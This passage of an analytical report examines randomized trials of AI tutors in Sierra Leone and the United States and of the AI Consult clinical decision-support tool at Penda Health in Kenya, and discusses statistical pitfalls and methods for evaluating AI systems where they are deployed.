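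The trial in Sierra Leone was larger, and its test was closer to ordinary schoolwork. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 seventh- and eighth-grade classrooms at 12 government-supported schools in Port Loko District. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used Gemini, Google's AI model, in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. They used its Guided Learning mode, which is meant to lead pupils toward an answer with questions. The other classrooms had their usual lessons.

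Teachers ran every session. They introduced the topic, had pupils work in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, and then led a class discussion. All the teachers, including those in the comparison classrooms, had one day of training before the trial, so the training cannot explain the result. Each school also had a field monitor, who charged the devices, fixed technical problems and reported canceled lessons. The monitors normally stayed outside the classroom.

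Pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 SD higher, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. An outside company wrote the test and scored it without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered topics from those eight weeks, and the rest covered broader material, including work from earlier grades.

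Gains varied widely with pupils' starting scores. A pupil who started one standard deviation (SD) above the average gained about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below it gained only about 0.06 SD. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading, little experience with computers and low motivation held some pupils back. Their data don't support the reading explanation, since pupils with better English reading scores did not gain more, though almost everyone in the sample read poorly.

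The results also differed by grade. Eighth graders gained about 0.35 SD, but seventh graders with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without it. Only 16 of the classrooms were seventh grade, so the loss may be due to chance. Still, a school planning to use Gemini with seventh graders can't assume that the average result applies to them.

Uptake was higher than the researchers expected, as they had seen estimates that only about 5 percent of people take up voluntary learning tools. In Sierra Leone, 69 percent of pupils in the Gemini classrooms reached the planned 12 hours, and the average was about 15 hours. But these were scheduled lessons, and the researchers counted hours mainly from attendance records, so a pupil who sat beside the one typing got full credit.

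The message records better show how much tutoring took place. Pupils and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages. The 871 pupils worked in pairs for an average of 15 hours, so each pair and Gemini exchanged about 17 messages an hour. If pupils wrote half of them, each pair typed something roughly every seven minutes. Much of a lesson was therefore discussion with the teacher or a partner, which may have been as useful as the chatbot. The trial measured the effect of the whole package, including the devices and the structured lessons, so it cannot isolate Gemini's contribution.

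### How eight weeks become "years of learning"

In Google's announcement of the result, Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, translates the gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress. The range matches a simple division, with typical progress in low- and middle-income countries taken to be 0.15 to 0.21 SD per school year:

0.258 / 0.21 = 1.2 years

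0.258 / 0.15 = 1.7 years

In eight weeks, the pupils moved up about ten places in a group of 100. The calculation that converts this gain into more than a year of schooling is correct, but it does not mean that they learned everything a school teaches in that year. The figure is large mainly because pupils in poorer countries often learn so little in a year of school.

The range of 1.2 to 1.7 years also leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it is based on several estimates of yearly progress but only one value for the effect, 0.258. Dividing the plausible range of effects by the same estimates of yearly progress gives about 0.1 to 3.3 years.

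The amount of knowledge a standard deviation represents also depends on which pupils took the test. Suppose a program raises the average score by 3 marks. If the standard deviation is 12 marks, the effect is 0.25 SD. In a group of more similar pupils, with a standard deviation of 6 marks, the same gain is 0.50 SD, and the number of "years" it converts to doubles.

Measuring an effect against local pupils' progress can give a very different result. In Rajasthan, pupils in the comparison schools gained 0.47 SD in mathematics in 18 months, or about 0.31 SD a year. By that standard, Mindspark's effect of 0.22 SD was worth about 0.7 years of progress, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 years by the international figures. In Sierra Leone, the comparison pupils' scores changed by only 0.007 SD during the trial, so dividing the effect by their progress would give an implausibly large number.

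The conversion also assumes that a short-term gain lasts as long as the gain from a year of schooling. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that pupils in Rajasthan kept 60 to 70 percent of a test-score gain from one year to the next. If the same is true in Sierra Leone, the gain of 0.258 SD would shrink to between 0.15 and 0.18 SD after a year. Nobody has yet reported a later test of the Sierra Leone pupils.

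The choice of test can matter even more. De Simone and colleagues estimate the gain in Edo at 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, which is about 0.31 SD divided by the same yearly figures. That effect includes the questions on digital skills and AI. The 0.23 SD gain in English alone would equal 1.1 to 1.5 years.

### Two American studies of routine use

Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, asks guiding questions and gives hints but is set up not to supply answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who were behind in mathematics already attended daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In randomly chosen grades, pupils used these sessions for Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo one click away. In the other grades, sessions continued as before, often with other practice software that had no AI tutor.

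The program raised mathematics scores by an average of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, counting pupils who had caught up and left the sessions. For a pupil who took part throughout the second year, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.14 SD. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, chose to "anchor on" the higher figure in his response, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The higher figure is a fair estimate of what a regular participant gained, but a school district deciding whether to buy the program would want the lower average.

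Even the higher figure is weak evidence of the AI's effect. The gains were similar to those earlier research had found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo, and the message records show that pupils made little use of the tutor. Although 96 percent tried it at least once, the typical pupil sent no messages on two-thirds of practice days and wrote to it in only 17 percent of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt, and only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

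In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but pupils' use of it did not detectably change. Required sessions had got pupils to practice, but they still had to choose to ask for help. Mindspark avoids this problem because pupils use its adaptive part simply by answering the next exercise. In Sierra Leone, where the task was to converse with the chatbot, teachers wrote starter prompts for pupils to type and put the beginnings of further questions on the blackboard.

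In a second study, even the practice was loosely supervised. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) followed 355 elementary pupils in two American school districts, who were supposed to use an AI reading tutor in at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, and others had a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading. In one district, the helpers were middle-school pupils.

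Among students working alone, 39 percent in one district and 47 percent in the other never used the tutor. Counting everyone, average use was about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, while the developer recommended at least 30. Stronger readers were more likely to use it. Human helpers raised average use by one minute a week in the first district and about four in the second, but reading scores did not improve.

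Every pupil in these trials had the AI tutor and only some had a helper, so the trials could not have shown whether the tutor itself works. Pupils also used the tutor so little that there was hardly anything to measure. Robinson said in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), "We never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out."

### Comparing the settings

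The trials alone can't show that AI tutors work in West Africa and fail in the United States, or that they work when an adult is in charge, because the trials differ in too many other ways.

How effective a tutor appears in a trial depends heavily on what the comparison pupils were doing. In Tennessee, they were also in small remedial groups, and at 14 of the 18 schools some or all of them used other practice software. In Sierra Leone, they had ordinary lessons in a country with few qualified teachers. The same tutor would probably look better there even if it taught equally well in both places. The pupils differed too. Those in Tennessee had been picked because they were behind, and the Sierra Leone trial suggests that such pupils benefit least from a chatbot.

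The trials in Edo and Sierra Leone were also shorter, at six and eight weeks. A new device may still be exciting for that long, and teachers in Sierra Leone described pupils rushing to class, but the novelty wears off over 18 months or two years. Each hour in the Gemini lessons raised scores by an estimated 0.016 SD, more than twice the rate in Rajasthan. Shorter trials and tests focused on recent lessons could both produce such a gap. Chance could too, because the plausible range for Gemini is 0.002 to 0.031 SD per hour.

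Some of the evidence for supervision comes from within one place, which makes it stronger than these comparisons between countries. In Uttar Pradesh, schools with the same software got very different results depending on whether they had an assistant. In Rajasthan, use halved when assistants became scarce. The American helpers also increased use, but from such a low level that it made no difference to reading. Most pupils seem to need supervision to practice regularly, but whether they learn from it still depends on the software and the lessons around it.

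The best evidence on scale comes from the Rajasthan trial, in which whole classes took part for 18 months during normal school hours, with the schools' own teachers in charge. However, these schools were larger and better equipped than most, and outside funders paid for the computers. By 2024–25, Mindspark was running in 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 pupils. Recent versions of the program have had the equivalent of one assistant for every eight schools, far less support than in the trial. New tests are needed to find out whether pupils still learn as much, because the software's usage records can only show whether they practice as much.

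The Gemini trial has not yet reached that stage. Each of its 12 schools had a monitor, and no school has tried the same lessons without one. A ministry that wanted to expand the program would first need to know who would charge the tablets and how many lessons would still take place on days when nobody charged them.

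## An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Researchers can test an AI tutor within weeks by giving pupils an exam. Final outcomes are harder to measure in primary care because most patients recover whatever the clinician does. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes during the visit, led to better notes in two large studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. But a randomized trial with 9,691 patients did not show that the tool made them healthier.

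### From a button to automatic alerts

Penda runs 16 clinics that are open 24 hours a day and receive about 400,000 visits a year. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. They treat everything from infants' fevers to high blood pressure, often with no specialist to consult.

Penda's first decision-support system, in 2019 and 2020, used fixed decision trees for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year, helped by other quality measures. In February 2024, Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which used a large language model and could comment on any condition. Clinicians had to click a button to get its advice. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician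 Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that they requested it in 21.7 percent of 258,106 visits, and that use rose from 4 to 47 percent over eight months. It concludes that overconfident clinicians will ask for help too rarely.

Two safety reviews of this version reached different conclusions. Penda's own team checked 100 cases and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's sample would have been less than one in a thousand, so the two sets of reviewers probably used different standards. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 percent of visits, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes.

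The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field, such as the patient's history, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The accompanying instructions describe Kenyan diseases and guidelines and Penda's procedures, and give examples of good alerts. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a check mark, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for serious problems, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

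OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a clinician who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed low hemoglobin and unusually small red blood cells. The AI tool flagged that the diagnosis did not account for these signs of anemia, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the record.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing and thresholds right. At first it considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had already explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised alerts about information that Penda does not routinely collect, such as a child's blood pressure. Penda added the green check mark because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

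### Models and clinicians on written cases

Language models do very well on written descriptions of patients, known as vignettes. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* compares five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 of them. Physicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing whether a clinician or a model had written them. The clinicians averaged 2.86 for agreement with guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The models also did better on avoiding harm and differed little from one another.

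*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in Rwanda, where 101 community health workers recorded questions about typical patients. GPT-4o averaged 4.48 out of 5, and all five models outscored local doctors and nurses. Four of the models scored only 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, while the fifth produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda.

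These tests used local cases and clinicians, which makes them more relevant than an American medical examination. But before the Rwandan test, nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recorded questions under rules that excluded inaudible recordings and cases with too little information. In a clinic, the model gets whatever the clinical officer has typed, and the officer's worst mistake may be failing to ask the patient a question. The raters also seemed to prefer the models' long, structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. Rutunda and colleagues caution that health workers might not follow a model's advice, which a test on written cases cannot measure.

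### The 2025 quality-improvement study

From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. (Their paper puts the group with the tool at 20,589 visits, which would make the total 39,579. OpenAI gives 20,859, which fits the published total, so one of the two figures probably has digits swapped.)

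To judge the quality of care, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know that the study involved an AI tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a 1 or 2 as a clinically meaningful error. The main results cover visits from March 1 onward.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
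|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits is a drop of 7.2 percentage points. If that is 12.7 percent of the original rate, the physicians must have found treatment errors in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and 49 percent with it. Yet of the patients Penda reached by phone eight days later, only about 4 percent said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors evidently made little difference to how patients felt by then.

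The physicians often disagreed with one another. When two of them rated the same visit, Korom and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For treatment errors, kappa was 0.22, which means that two physicians agreed in roughly 61 percent of cases. They would have agreed about half the time by chance, since about half of visits had such an error. Random disagreement like this tends to hide a real difference between two groups rather than create a false one.

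A bias that all the raters shared would be more serious. The tool prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters with it and 490 without it. A physician who sees only the record cannot always tell a more thorough examination from a fuller description of the same examination. Ratings by two OpenAI models showed a 19 to 22 percent reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13 percent in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger figure may arise because a similar model had guided the clinicians' notes. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

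### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

The tool achieved little in its first weeks because clinicians often ignored it. Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool silently for the comparison group to count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert.

Penda's staff discovered some of the reasons only by watching clinicians at work. When many people used the tool at once, it responded too slowly to be useful, a problem Thai nurses also had with Google's eye-screening system. Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Other clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

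In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic demonstrated it and coached others, and managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20 percent in the group with the tool and stayed near 40 percent in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 13 percent in this period, compared with 4 percent in the first month, and the earlier reduction could have been due to chance. Coaching probably helped, but by then Penda had also fixed the software and clinicians had more practice.

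Acting on the alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Over time, the share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent in the group with the tool, with no similar drop in the other group. Clinicians may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that did not trigger alerts.

The study did not establish a benefit to patients. Penda reached fewer than 40 percent of patients in its follow-up calls. Of those, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the comparison group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One infant in the AI group died after a visit in which the tool had raised several red alerts, including a recommendation to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably.

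### Judging care without seeing the patient

A study in Kano, Nigeria, compared reviews of notes with the judgment of physicians who had examined the same patients. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers write a care plan for each of 660 patients, get feedback from a language model and then revise the plan. A physician examined and treated the patient, then rated both plans without being told which was which. (The ratings cover only later patients, because a software error had initially put the plans in a fixed order.)

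The health workers said the tool improved care in 95 percent of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients. But the physicians found errors in about 63 percent of the revised plans, compared with 64 percent of the originals. Laboratory tests showed no clear benefit either. With the model's feedback, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anemia, and they did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

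For 59 patients, doctors from a university and a teaching hospital also rated the plans from the written records. The share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined those patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could have been due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned people with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued the extra treatment more. The academic doctors may have been right, since they had more training, but the on-site physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

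The researchers chose those 59 cases because the original plans had serious errors or the revisions made a large difference, so the 16-point figure does not apply to patients in general. The Nigerian health workers also had less clinical responsibility than Penda's clinical officers. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a drop in errors on paper, such as Penda's 13 percent, improves care by the same amount.

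### The randomized trial

PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored a trial at Penda to find out whether patients benefited. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making*, written before the trial began, described the aim as reducing the number of patients who return with unresolved problems or need emergency care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

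The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They assigned clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who used the tool for one patient could apply what they learned to the next. Between April 22 and July 16, 2025, they enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Staff who did not know which group a patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

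The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription, and death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians independently assessed each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

The main analysis covers 9,347 patients and excludes those the researchers could not reach and those who had seen several clinicians. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a plausible range of 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favors the tool, but the range includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

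Deaths and hospitalizations were also similar in the two groups, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it. An independent review attributed none of them to the tool, but the numbers are too small to rule out a rare harm.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages show slightly more failures with the tool, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The adjusted odds ratio suggests about 23 percent fewer, but NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that this decrease was not statistically significant.

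The most likely explanation is that the two groups' patients came from a different mix of clinics. In the 2025 study, Penda had split each clinic's clinicians between the two groups, but the trial's published methods don't mention doing this. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

Suppose that without the tool, treatment fails for 4 percent of patients at Zimmerman and 1 percent at Pipeline, and that the tool cuts both rates by a quarter. (These failure rates are invented, but the patient numbers come from the trial.)

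| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 3% of 1,088 patients | 4% of 401 patients |
| Pipeline | 0.75% of 90 patients | 1% of 585 patients |
| Both clinics together | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The tool helps at both clinics but appears harmful overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic largely corrects it by comparing patients at the same clinic. The trial's analysis also allows for differences between clinicians, so a few busy clinicians with many failures have less influence than they do in the raw percentages.

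The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, though it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. Agweyu and colleagues note that the estimates favored the tool at 14 of 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it seems, because the clinics averaged only about 12 failures each, and the method pulls such uncertain estimates toward the overall result.

### Notes, prescriptions and red alerts

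The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating rose by 74 percent for the diagnosis, 71 percent for the treatment plan and 68 percent for completeness. However, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so the model may have written some of the better text.

Measures that depended less on the quality of the writing changed little. Among patients with a fever, 76 percent received antibiotics with the tool and 79 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. They classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes, and the researchers suggest this may be because the tool had identified some patients as already having it.

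Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. The model cost 4 cents per patient, less than this saving, but the comparison excludes the cost of building and supporting the software. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, which makes the result more tentative. Clinicians may have prescribed cheaper antibiotics rather than fewer.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 percent and did not follow 23.2 percent. In 716 cases, the panel thought the clinician's response was not justified. An evaluation of the model's advice alone would have given the tool an excellent score and missed the problem with how clinicians responded to it.

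### How many patients a trial would need

The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 percent to 1 percent. That was a very ambitious target for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, the usual formula for the number of patients per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

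The 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when the tool does nothing, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 10,800

The trial had fewer than half that many patients per group. Detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.74 percent, which would match the 13 percent reduction in treatment errors, would require more than 40,000 patients per group.

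These numbers assume that every patient provides independent information. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, because a careful clinician is careful with all of them. With m patients per clinician and a correlation of r between their outcomes, the required number grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × r

The trial had about 91 patients per clinician. With groups of that size, even a correlation of 0.01 between the outcomes of patients who see the same clinician multiplies the required sample by 1.9, from 10,800 to about 20,500 patients per group, or 41,000 in total.

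Penda receives ten times that many visits a year, but extending the trial with the same clinicians would not have been enough. At a correlation of 0.01, one clinician's patients provide at most as much information as 100 independent patients, however many the clinician sees. The 52 clinicians in the AI group could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 5,200 independent patients, about half of the 10,800 needed. With 91 patients per clinician, the trial would have needed about 225 clinicians per group.

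Detecting an effect on deaths and hospitalizations would require an even larger trial. Detecting a fall from 0.4 to 0.3 percent takes about 55,000 patients per group before allowing for clustering. Bilal Mateen of PATH, the trial's senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### Explanations for the result

The tool may not help patients. The trial's results are compatible with this, as is the lack of change in prescribing and in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. The Nigerian study similarly found better ratings for the notes but little sign of better care.

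The trial's results are equally compatible with a small benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more. If the estimate of five is correct, using the tool for all 400,000 of Penda's annual visits would prevent about 2,000 failures, at a cost of $16,000 in model fees. A trial of this size would probably miss a benefit that small, even though it could be well worth having.

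The comparison group may also have made a benefit harder to detect. Penda's earlier rollout ended only four days before the trial began, so many clinicians in the comparison group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. If they had learned from it, as Korom and colleagues believe clinicians did, their patients would have benefited too. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, so it tested ordinary use rather than the most the tool could achieve.

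Some benefits would not appear within 14 days. Many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without treatment, while untreated high blood pressure causes damage over years. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a cold whose fast heart rate triggered a yellow alert to check his heart. The clinical officer heard a whooshing sound through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and nobody had found the defect for two weeks, a trial like Penda's would have recorded no failure.

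Patients' behavior can also be a misleading measure of the quality of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate ones. People who expect an antibiotic may be less satisfied when a clinician correctly withholds it. A different outcome measure might therefore have shown a benefit, though the trial measured several aspects of long-term care, such as starting treatment for high blood pressure, and found no improvement.

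Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's care was already too good for the tool to improve it much, since the network audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback. This explanation is less convincing, because the physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool. In Nigeria, where 64 percent of plans had errors, the model's feedback did little to reduce them. Treatment failures, however, were already rare at Penda, so an effect on patients would be easier to detect at a clinic where they are more common.

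### The outdated model

A supporter of the technology can reasonably object that the trial tested an obsolete model, GPT-4o. It was no longer OpenAI's best model when the trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and it was further behind when the results appeared in June 2026. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its newer model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own medical benchmark.

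The objection is partly right. The panel's review of red alerts covered only problems that GPT-4o had flagged, and a stronger model might find problems that GPT-4o missed. Clinicians might also act on more of the advice if it were better. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who found the boy's heart defect, told NPR that the recommendations were helpful about half the time.

But a stronger model would not necessarily solve the main problem in the trial, which was that clinicians often did not act on good advice. 92 percent of red alerts were already judged safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor." The Kenyan test on written cases also found little difference between models, though such a test may be too easy to separate them.

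Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, judging that the slower reasoning models would give their advice too late for clinicians to use. A newer model would also have to respond quickly enough for a busy clinic, whatever its benchmark scores. Whether a new model needs a new trial depends on what else changes with it. A trial large enough to detect a modest benefit would take so long that the model it tested would probably also be out of date by the end.

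## How to design an evaluation for the place of use

An AI system can give sound advice and still help its users little, so an evaluation has to cover the phones, the connection, the users and the institution as well as the model. Development organizations and researchers have begun to publish methods for this, but they disagree about the order of the steps, and most of the methods are too new to have a track record.

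### Four levels of evaluation

Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) draws on 30 experts in computer science, economics, gender studies and development. It divides evaluation into four levels. For a phone helpline that advises pregnant women, they might look like this:

| Level | Question | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Share of test answers that midwives accept | A good average hides a missed emergency |
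| Product | Do people use it and come back? | Share of callers who call again within a month | Women call again because the first answer confused them |
| User | Does it change what users think, feel or do? | Share who say they went for a checkup | Women overstate their visits |
| Impact | Does it improve health, learning or income? | Complications among women offered the helpline and among similar women without it | The second group uses another chatbot |

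At the model level, experts write ideal answers to typical questions and compare the system's answers with them. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, an earlier statement of the four levels by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, scores a helpline's answers for relevance, empathy and completeness. In the paper's example, the helpline scores 93 percent for connecting a woman with a headache, vomiting and blurred vision to a nurse, and 67 percent for a curt reply to a woman upset by a family quarrel. A helpline could keep a high average while missing one emergency in twenty, so the playbook also requires at least one separate safety measure, with a pass mark that the team sets before launch. Its minimum of 30 to 50 test questions is enough to find gross faults, but a system that answers all 50 correctly could still be wrong about 6 percent of the time.

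Product-level usage figures are easy to collect but also easy to misread. CGD reports that FarmerChat users who opened its visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean they were interested or confused. When a phone company waived data charges for the app, users asked 31 percent more questions, so a fall in use may reflect the price of data rather than the quality of the answers.

At the user level, results depend on whether people can use the AI during the test. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, reviewed 28 deployments and found that evaluators often mistook performance with AI help for a lasting gain in ability. A health worker who answers correctly with an assistant may do no better than before if the battery dies. If the program is meant to teach her, the evaluators should test her without the assistant.

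### When to run the outcome trial

Abrol and colleagues advise funders to ask for evidence from the first three levels before they pay for an impact trial. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes running the trial earlier in the product's life and repeating it. The team still first checks that the model and product work and that users show some early change. As soon as the product is reasonably stable, the team runs a trial comparing people who have it with people who don't. It then improves the product through A/B tests, which are quicker because they need only existing users. It runs a new trial once the product, its users or their surroundings have changed enough to cast doubt on the old result.

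For example, a trial might find that a tutoring app raises test scores by 0.15 SD, and a later A/B test might find that a new version adds 0.03 SD. Estimating the new version's effect at 0.18 SD assumes that the gains add up and that pupils without the app still learn at the same rate as during the trial. If their schools have improved, the app may now add less, and no A/B test can detect this because everyone in it has the app. A/B tests also often use a quick stand-in for learning, such as minutes of practice. A new version with more games could raise practice time but teach less.

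A large practical advantage of IDinsight's order is that people without the product are much easier to find before its general release. Its drawback is the risk of paying for a trial of a product that will soon change. Small teams often follow neither order. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organizations that build such tools and found that they start with whatever risk worries them most. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a rough WhatsApp chatbot straight to users because it didn't know whether they would want one. Going straight to users is reasonable for a tool that can do little harm, but a tool that might advise a mother to keep a sick child at home needs safety tests first.

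### The people and offices around the system

The person who uses a tool is often not the person it is meant to help. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* gives the example of a midwife with a tool that predicts high-risk pregnancies. She may use it perfectly and refer every woman it flags, but the women benefit only if they can travel and the hospital has room. Oral rehydration, a cheap treatment for diarrhea, had similar difficulties. The salt and sugar solution worked, but clinicians preferred drips and mothers wanted something that would stop the diarrhea. The treatment succeeded after programs trained mothers and community health workers to prepare it themselves.

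IDinsight therefore recommends a process evaluation before any impact trial. The evaluators list everyone whose work the tool affects, write down what each of them must do differently, and check whether they do it. They also check whether the work can continue once outside support ends. If the midwives' referrals never reach a doctor, the program can fix that first instead of running a year-long trial and then blaming the tool for the failure.

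Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that evaluators should treat a system and the public body that uses it "as one object." A landslide warning, for instance, is only as useful as the state's ability to get it to a village and rescue people there. They audited a national child-welfare model in Latin America that scores 3.9 million children and suggests alerts for the 5 percent with the highest scores. Its AUC was 0.94, and at the alert threshold it caught 73 percent of the children whom the authorities separated from their families. But only about 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, so of the roughly 50 alerts caseworkers would receive per 1,000 children, only about 2 would be correct. Whether such a model helps depends largely on how many families the caseworkers can visit and what they do on those visits.

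Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, an auditing organization, and rely mainly on its cases. Their argument is sound, but a single combined result is hard to learn from. If people die in a landslide despite a warning system, the death toll does not show whether the forecast or the rescue failed. An evaluation also needs to measure each part separately.

### Testing the whole system under bad conditions

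Lorvo (2026) points out in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* that AI developers usually test their products in controlled settings with the best digital infrastructure. *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that covers everything between the user's question and the system's response. For a voice service, this includes the microphone, the speech recognition, the software that produces the answer, and whatever happens when a request fails.

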